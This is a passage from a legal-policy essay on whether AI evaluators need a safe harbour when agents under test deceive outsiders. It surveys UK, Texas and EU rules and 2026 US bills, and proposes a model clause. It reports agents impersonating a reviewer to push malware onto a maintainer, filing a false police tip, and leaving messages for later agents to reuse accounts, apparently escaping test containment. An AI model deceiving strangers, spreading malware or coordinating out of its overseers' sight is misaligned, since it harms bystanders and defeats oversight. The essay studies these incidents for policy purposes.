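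The proposal would not cover AISI's agent, because writing to a maintainer as "Lena Brandt" is not scanning. Some of The Record's sources thought the reforms were meant mainly to reduce the government's own legal exposure, because officials had acknowledged that the Act was constraining police and the National Cyber Security Centre, but the reported defence would still not protect a government evaluator in AISI's position.

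The Home Office said it was still refining its proposal, so the final version may be broader. No such defence is known to have become law. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another part of the same reforms, a power to restrict people whom police consider a cyber threat, is not due until late 2027 or early 2028. For now, a researcher in Britain depends on prosecutors' discretion. One researcher told The Record that a senior police officer had advised them not to worry about having accessed a criminal's network, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. The officer was probably right, but an insurer would not accept that advice as assurance.

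### The Texas defence for violations found by testing

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions red-teaming directly. It prohibits people from developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as inciting self-harm or crime, unlawful discrimination, and making child abuse images, but a defendant isn't liable if it discovers a violation through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing". Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the defendant can't fix. The Texas legislature held no regular session in 2026, so the defence is probably unchanged.

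The defence is meant to encourage companies to look for problems. Without it, a developer whose testing revealed that its model discriminated against some users would have created evidence against itself. The law protects a defendant that discovers a violation through a test, but it does not clearly protect one whose test causes the violation, which is the problem when an agent deceives an outsider.

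The testing defence also covers only claims under the Act itself. Demir lives in Texas, but the Act gives private individuals no right to sue, so he would rely on older laws such as defamation. The defence does not apply to those laws or to Texas's online impersonation felony, which is in a separate code. The Act also lets approved companies test AI products for up to 36 months without some of the usual state licences, but that exemption would not help here because the agent did not need a licence to write as "Lena Brandt".

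### Britain's scheme for testing models for abuse images

Under British law, making a child abuse image is a crime even if an AI model generates it and no real child is involved. An evaluator who asks a model for such an image, to check that it refuses, therefore risks committing the offence if the model complies. In November 2025, the government added a power to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise selected AI developers and child protection organisations to run these tests. Ministers intended the power to cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent too.

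This protection is close to the strongest a tester could have, because it would remove criminal liability for the forbidden act itself. It is also very narrow, covering only authorised testers and only the specified offences concerning images. Ministers have to make regulations specifying who may test and under what safeguards, and none are known to be in force.

The scheme can be so generous because a properly run test affects no one outside it. The model produces an image in a closed environment, and the tester records the result and destroys the image. If an agent in such a test got onto the internet and sent the image to a stranger, the reason for the exemption would no longer apply, and a court would be unlikely to find that the tester's permission covered what followed.

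### Supervised testing under the EU's AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a regulator supervises the test. Article 57 requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes. These are legal arrangements in which a company agrees a plan with the regulator, then develops and tests its AI system under supervision for a limited time before selling it.

A company that keeps to the plan and follows the regulator's guidance in good faith can't be fined for breaking the AI Act. If another authority, such as a data protection regulator, was actively involved and gave guidance, the company is also protected from fines under the law that authority enforces. But under the same paragraph of Article 57, participants remain liable for any damage their experiments cause to third parties. A maintainer with a valid claim for clean-up costs would therefore have the same claim if the agent had been running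 in a sandbox test.

Article 60 lets companies test some high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and education, on real people outside a sandbox. A regulator must approve the plan, and the test can last up to six months, extendable once by the same length. Qualified people must oversee it, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Article 60 also makes the company liable for any damage it causes during the test.

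Under Article 61, participants must normally give informed consent beforehand. The company has to tell them what the test is for, how long it will last, what inconvenience it might cause, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement if asking for consent would prevent the test, but the test must not harm participants, and the company must delete their personal data afterwards.

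Suppose a company in Dublin has approval to test an agent that screens job applicants, all of whom have signed consent forms. The agent decides to check one applicant's references and writes to her former boss under an invented name, pretending to be an old colleague. The boss hasn't signed a consent form. The Act defines a subject of real-world testing as a person who "participates" in it, so the company could argue that the boss wasn't a subject and that it didn't need his consent. The regulator could reply that the agent made him a subject by involving him in the test. Either way, the approval gives the company no defence if he sues.

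AISI could not have relied on these rules in July because it is outside the EU, it had no approved plan, and a hacking exercise is not a test of a hiring or credit system. The Act's separate research exemption might help an evaluator against an EU regulator, but it does not determine the outcome of private claims either.

In 2026, EU legislators agreed to the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that gives member states more time to set up their sandboxes. The Commission's original proposal also extended real-world testing to more kinds of high-risk system, but it did not change the rules that require informed consent or make companies pay for damage.

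### How the protections compare

The table lists protections roughly from weakest to strongest. The last column assumes that an agent has lied to an outsider and tried to give them malware, as in AISI's test.

| Protection | Who can use it | What it shields them from | Main conditions | Would it cover the agent's conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company safe harbours** | Researchers testing that company's systems | Legal action by that company | Good faith; avoiding harm | No, and an outsider isn't bound |
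| **US Justice Department policy** | Security researchers | Federal computer misuse charges | Work designed to avoid any harm | Perhaps the false account, but not the malware |
| **US copyright exemption** | Security researchers | Claims over bypassing technical locks | Good faith; lawful access to the device or system | No |
| **EU sandboxes** | Companies with an agreed plan | Some regulatory fines | Following the plan and the regulator's guidance | Not against a claim for damage |
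| **EU real-world testing** | Companies with an approved plan | Being unable to test lawfully before sale | Informed consent, oversight and reversible decisions | No |
| **Texas AI law** | Defendants that discover their own violations | State penalties under that law | Discovery through testing or similar means | No |
| **UK defence, as reported in May 2026** | About 300 accredited people | Computer misuse charges over scanning | Testing personally; stopping once they find a flaw | No |
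| **Belgian law** | Anyone who reports a flaw | Hacking charges | Proportionate methods and prompt reports | No |
| **Portuguese law** | Anyone who reports a flaw | Hacking charges | No phishing, social engineering or malware | No |
| **UK abuse-image testing** | Testers whom ministers authorise | Offences over making the images | Conditions set in regulations | No |

Most of these rules protect a tester from the state or from the owner of the system under test. In AISI's case, that system was a model, and its developer had no complaint. Bystanders did, and hardly any of the rules affect what they can claim. The rules in Belgium and Portugal come closest, because they excuse some intrusions on people who never agreed to a test. But those exemptions are meant for researchers who find a flaw, touch as little as possible and tell the truth about what they found, and an agent that invents a reviewer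 to get its own malware accepted does the opposite.

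## What should a safe harbour for AI testing require?

No existing protection covers an evaluator whose AI agent deceives an outsider, but a legislature could write one that does. It would have to decide whether evaluators deserve a safe harbour and what they should owe people like Demir in return.

### The case for protecting evaluators

Governments increasingly want independent bodies to check AI developers' work. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires leading developers to submit their safety frameworks to annual outside audits, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation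 (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate to make independent audits mandatory.

These rules don't necessarily require anyone to run an agent on the open internet, because an auditor can check a safety framework mostly by reading documents. But checking whether a model's safeguards work requires running the model. It seems unfair for the state to demand that work while leaving testers unsure whether they could be prosecuted for it.

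Researchers first asked for a safe harbour when the main threat to them came from developers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, asked AI companies to promise not to sue people who tested models in good faith and followed the rules for disclosing flaws, and not to close their accounts. To support the promise about accounts, independent reviewers would vet researchers or hear appeals. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by many of the same researchers, widened the proposal to cover reports of all kinds of flaws, including those that affect several companies' models. In June 2025, a report on AI policy in California recommended a safe harbour for outside evaluators, according to The Verge's *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*, but the state's SB 53 doesn't contain one. Like the earlier versions, HackerOne's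 safe harbour wording for AI research protects a researcher only from the developer.

AI agents add another argument for protection, which is that current law gives evaluators a reason not to watch their own tests. AISI's best defence is that its staff didn't know about the lies. An evaluator that monitored its test live would know about them, and might have to explain why it took ten minutes to stop the agent. The doctrine of wilful blindness is too narrow to remove this incentive, but a safe harbour that required live monitoring would remove it.

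Fear of liability may also discourage disclosure. AISI published an admission that a claimant's lawyer could use against it. A more cautious evaluator would have left the admission out, and other evaluators would then have learned less.

There is little evidence for this fear, however. AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI all disclosed their incidents in 2026 without a safe harbour, and no evaluator is known to have cancelled an agent test because of legal risk. Supporters can reply that a five-person non-profit might behave differently from a government body and two very large companies, which is plausible but which nobody has shown.

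### The case against

The main objection to a safe harbour is that outsiders would bear the harm from the tests it protects. AISI's agents failed partly because a student and a maintainer were careful. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on "human vigilance". If a safe harbour also blocked civil claims, evaluators would in effect be relying on unpaid strangers to keep their tests safe.

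A safe harbour could also weaken the incentive to contain agents. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that liability gives companies a direct financial reason to find risks and build protections before anyone gets hurt. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) says that a proposed framework for governing AI uses liability for severe harms as a backstop, with "no blanket safe harbor". LawAI, a legal research group, argues that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. On that view, a worthwhile test would still be worth running if the evaluator had to compensate a maintainer for lost time.

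Evaluators can reasonably reply that the public gets most of the benefit of a safety test while the evaluator would bear all the cost. A company that sells a model can raise its prices to cover claims, but a non-profit that publishes its findings for free can't. Full liability could therefore lead to too few tests. That is a reason for somebody else, such as the developer or the taxpayer, to share the cost, but it doesn't justify leaving Demir to bear it.

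Evaluators can also argue that a conditional safe harbour strengthens containment, because anyone who fails to contain an agent loses the protection. Critics would answer that evaluators will come to treat the conditions as a checklist. LawAI makes a similar complaint about safety plans, saying it wants labs to ask what would make their systems safe, not just which boxes they have to check.

The case for a safe harbour rests mostly on evaluators' fear of prosecution, while the objections are mostly about compensation for harm. A legislature could therefore protect evaluators from criminal charges and still make them pay for harm they cause.

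### What the 2026 proposals say

None of the main federal proposals has become law. Some deal with evaluators and others with liability, but hardly any connect the two.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Developers could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The draft covers catastrophes on the same scale as those in California's SB 53. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft's provisions on overriding state laws. The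 published accounts describe what evaluators would have to report, but mention no rule about harm that evaluators cause.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July version, would require evaluators to hold a licence and show that they are independent of the AI industry. It lists several grounds for revoking a licence, such as using obsolete methods, but none of them mentions harm to outsiders. The bill's definitions also have two consequences for the incidents of 2026:

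- **Supplying a model for a test:** This doesn't count as "deploying" it if evaluation is the main purpose. Duties that begin with deployment would therefore not have applied when Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 to AISI.
- **Reportable incidents:** Loss of control of a model counts even if nobody is hurt, unlike under California's SB 53. But deception counts only if the model deceives its own developer, and not if the test was designed to provoke it.

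A false endorsement aimed at a maintainer would therefore not be reportable just because it was a lie. The office of Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the bill, says that breaking the reporting rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day (2026). Trahan has since released a revised version of the bill.

A provision in a Massachusetts economic development bill would make large developers hire outside evaluators to test their models for catastrophic risk. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) says the tests would happen every four months. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI preferred annual audits like those in Illinois. In early September, a committee of both chambers was still deciding whether to keep the provision. More frequent tests would give an agent more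 chances to reach a stranger, but neither article mentions who would pay if that happened.

The proposals on liability are more relevant. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Neither account limits this liability to models on sale, but neither mentions tests or evaluators. Stanciuc also describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. That bill would need an exception for evaluators, because a developer might otherwise refuse to switch off its filters for a body like AISI.

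The Senate's main negotiators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, have discussed a duty of care. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. The reported terms do not cover harm during tests, and a duty limited to catastrophic risks would not help a maintainer.

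The SAFE AI Act, by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, is the most relevant proposal. In a press release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complains that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The press release doesn't specify who should compensate the victims, but according to Hashim and colleagues, a later discussion draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The "Lena Brandt" comment fits that description very well.

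The same draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies. If an official ran a badly designed test and the agent lied to a stranger, the developer might be liable for a test it didn't control, while the government would keep its immunities. Hashim and colleagues don't say how the draft deals with this. They report that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. None of the accounts of these proposals describes a safe harbour for evaluators.

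### Who should qualify?

A safe harbour can protect testers based on their status, such as being registered evaluators, or based on their conduct. Anthropic's draft AI bill shows the risk of relying on status. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the bill has no licensing requirements and lets evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. If registration also protected companies from prosecution, some might register mainly for that protection.

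A licence like the FRONTIER Act's would exclude the worst testers, but also many good ones. A university laboratory might not apply, and a developer's own testing team could never show it was independent. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had serious incidents in tests of their own models, so a safe harbour for independent evaluators alone would leave out much of the testing that matters. Developers can afford good lawyers, but their employees can face criminal charges for running a test, just as a non-profit's employees can.

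A safe harbour should probably protect anyone who files a plan with a regulator before the test and then meets its conditions. Requiring the plan in advance would stop a hacker from claiming after an arrest that the attack was an evaluation.

### Which liabilities should it lift?

For criminal liability, the law should list the offences it covers, such as computer misuse, fraud and false reports. It would also have to account for different jurisdictions. The false murder tip raises a question of Pennsylvania law, so a federal safe harbour wouldn't help there unless Congress overrode state offences. The UK Parliament could protect AISI's staff in England, but couldn't stop a prosecutor in California from charging them.

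A regulator should still be able to investigate incidents and order changes, or it would learn nothing from the reports it receives. It could waive fines for evaluators that met the conditions.

Protection from civil claims is different because it takes away the victim's right to sue. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* explains that the RISE Act, an earlier Senate bill, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they published their evaluation methods and known failures. They would have lost that protection if they acted recklessly or failed to update the information within 30 days. This exchange makes some sense for a doctor who chooses an AI product and can read about its flaws first. Demir had no such choice, so publishing a model's flaws would be poor compensation for losing his right to sue.

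### Immunity, defence or charging policy?

Suppose an evaluator's live monitor fails for 20 minutes, and an agent opens a fake account during the gap. The evaluator has met every other condition. The evaluator's liability then depends on the kind of protection the law gives.

Under an immunity, the evaluator can ask a judge to dismiss the case at the start. This gives the most certainty, but the judge may have to decide whether 20 minutes matters before hearing all the evidence. Under a defence, the evaluator may have to wait for a trial, which is expensive and frightening even for people who win. Under a charging policy, the prosecutor decides whether to bring charges, so the evaluator has the least certainty.

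A defence that a judge can consider before trial would be a sensible compromise. The law should also specify who has to prove what. American defendants often have to prove an affirmative defence, while English law sometimes requires only some evidence of the defence before the prosecution must disprove it. The English approach suits evaluators, provided they have kept the records a prosecutor would need.

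### What should evaluators have to do?

The most important condition is a technical limit on whom the agent can reach. AISI gave its agent internet access so that it could download tools, but that doesn't require being able to post comments or send files to strangers. AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber ranges. A written instruction to leave outsiders alone is useful but would not be enough, because, as AISI says, good containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing to stay within its boundaries.

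Such limits make a test less realistic. An evaluator that needs human targets could recruit consenting participants, and one that needs the open internet could justify this in its plan. Evaluators should also check that the agent can solve the task by the intended route, because AISI's prompts sometimes mistakenly indicated that it could not.

Live monitoring should mean that software or staff can block an action, not just record it. AISI's agents began to misbehave on a Saturday, and the alert came on Tuesday morning. Even an email that staff read on Monday would have come too late to stop most of the misbehaviour.

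The stop procedure has to cover more than one run. One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents and explaining how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these. Terminating the first run would not have prevented this, so evaluators should also suspend related tests and remove whatever an agent has left behind.

A safe harbour should require the evaluator to keep complete logs, so that it can prove what it did and outsiders can prove what happened to them. It should also set a deadline for reading the logs, since otherwise the evaluator could postpone its duty to notify anyone by leaving them unread.

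Notice should go to the people affected as well as the authorities. In October, the Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", according to Stanciuc. A useful notice to Demir would have told him promptly which accounts belonged to the agent and which statements were false. Repair should include a public correction, so that anyone reading the project's page could see that Demir had been right.

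### Separating punishment from compensation

A criminal conviction marks somebody as deserving blame, which is why it usually requires a guilty mind. Compensation only moves a loss from one person to another, and the law sometimes requires it from people who were not at fault. A company that uses explosives may have to pay for a neighbour's broken windows even if it was careful and committed no crime. The EU's regulatory sandboxes already protect participants from fines but leave them liable for damage.

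Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a University of Houston law professor, warned that current law might hold nobody responsible when an AI agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. Strict civil liability would fix the part of this problem that matters most to victims and give evaluators a reason to do more than the checklist requires.

Existing proposals for strict liability address much larger harms. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has published a model state bill on catastrophic harm that would void contracts requiring others to cover a frontier developer's liability. A law that helped maintainers would have to cover small losses and, above all, lost time, which courts rarely compensate. It could set a fixed hourly rate to avoid disputes over the value of a volunteer's time.

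The law could also require evaluators to carry insurance, but insurers have begun to exclude generative AI from ordinary policies. If small evaluators couldn't buy coverage, the requirement would effectively ban them from testing.

A compensation fund would avoid this. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers finance, pays people injured by uninsured drivers. A levy on AI developers could finance similar payments to outsiders. Suppose a fund pays $100 for each hour people lose. If three people lose 32 hours in total to an incident, the fund pays them $3,200. If six developers each contribute $50,000 a year, the fund can cover more than 90 such incidents annually, before administrative costs. It could also pay Demir without requiring him to overcome the United Kingdom's immunity in a Texas court. The fund should recover its money from evaluators that broke the conditions, so that careful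 evaluators don't subsidise careless ones. None of the 2026 proposals is known to include such a fund.

### A model clause

The following clause is an illustration and doesn't come from any bill.

A safe harbour should give an evaluator and its staff a defence to charges of computer misuse, fraud, impersonation or making false reports to public bodies that arise from an AI agent's conduct in a test. The evaluator must have filed a test plan with the regulator beforehand, and nobody running the test may have intended the agent to deceive or harm an outsider, or known that it was doing so and failed to stop it promptly. Technical limits must have restricted the agent's contact with outsiders to what the plan justified, and a monitor able to block the agent's actions must have watched the test throughout. The evaluator must also have kept full logs and reviewed them within 14 days of the test.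 If it discovered that the agent had deceived or harmed an outsider, it must have notified that outsider and the regulator, and begun repairs, within 72 hours. If the defendant produces evidence of these facts, the prosecution should have to disprove at least one of them, and either side should be able to ask a judge to rule before trial. The evaluator should have to compensate outsiders for reasonable losses, including time at a fixed hourly rate, whether or not anyone was at fault, but it should be able to recover a fair share from the developer. If the evaluator cannot pay or is immune, the compensation fund should have to pay.

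### The clause applied to three cases

The table assumes that the clause was in force everywhere and that each evaluator had filed a plan. In the third case, a company orders an agent to pose as invented customers and persuade help-desk staff at 50 shops to reset passwords.

| Condition | AISI test | Philadelphia tip | Ordered deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(a) No human intended or knowingly allowed it** | Met | Met | Not met |
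| **(b) Technical limits** | Probably not met | Unclear | Depends on the plan |
| **(c) Live monitor** | Not met | Not met | Possibly met |
| **(d) Logs reviewed in 14 days** | Met | Not met | Possibly met |
| **(e) Notice in 72 hours** | Unclear | Not met | Possibly met |
| **Is there a defence?** | No | No | No |
| **Is compensation due?** | Yes | Yes, if police lost time | Yes |

AISI would not qualify for the safe harbour because it lacked live monitoring. Its general security system didn't watch the agent's actions as they happened, although AISI's lawyers could argue that the system was enough because it raised the alarm and staff stopped the runs within an hour. Condition (b) is harder to apply. If AISI had written in its plan that the agent needed the internet to download tools, the open connection would have gone well beyond what the plan justified. If it had written that the agent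 needed unrestricted access for realism, AISI might have met the condition with a worse plan. A regulator would therefore have to review plans as well as collect them.

If AISI's staff lost the defence, a prosecutor would still have to prove the required mental element to convict them. The clause would matter more to an evaluator that repeats the test in December 2026, knowing the risk but using proper limits and a monitor. If an agent still deceived someone, the clause would give the evaluator's staff a clear answer to a charge of recklessness.

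In the case of the Philadelphia tip, Anthropic would fail condition (d) because it found the tip after 72 days, and condition (e) because it waited about nine more days before telling the police. An evaluator that found a false tip after 72 days and reported it the next morning would meet condition (e), which is why condition (d) sets a deadline for reviewing logs. That deadline of 14 days may be unrealistic for a company with more than 100,000 test runs to check, but it is still a long time in a murder inquiry. A legislature could reasonably remove false police reports from the list of protected offences, because a false sighting might direct suspicion at an innocent person.

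The compensation rule would also make Anthropic pay more for having been honest. Police officers searched their records because Anthropic told them about the tip, and that search accounted for most of the cost. A company like Anthropic could easily afford the hourly rate, but the law would need a much larger penalty for concealment to ensure that telling the truth always cost less.

A condition that excludes deception the tester orders or knowingly allows would deny protection to the company that targets the 50 shops, however good its monitoring. That is the right result, and the company may well be guilty of computer misuse. But the same condition would exclude a researcher who tells an agent to pose as an invented job applicant to test for racial discrimination, although courts have tolerated similar deception by humans. The researcher's work wouldn't become illegal, but they would have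 to rely on existing law. The condition would also exclude the researchers in the TaskRabbit exchange if they saw the lie about poor eyesight and let it continue, which seems harsh for a lie told to get past one CAPTCHA.

The hardest case is an evaluator that doesn't tell the agent to deceive anyone. It wants to know whether the agent will lie to real people, so it sets a task that the agent can't complete honestly and leaves it able to contact a few strangers. Its staff could say they hoped the agent would refuse, but a prosecutor would say they designed the test to produce the lie and therefore intended it. The word "intended" in condition (a) doesn't settle this. A stricter clause could also exclude anyone who expected the agent to deceive outsiders, but that might exclude every evaluator who has read AISI's report, because the report gives them reason to expect it.
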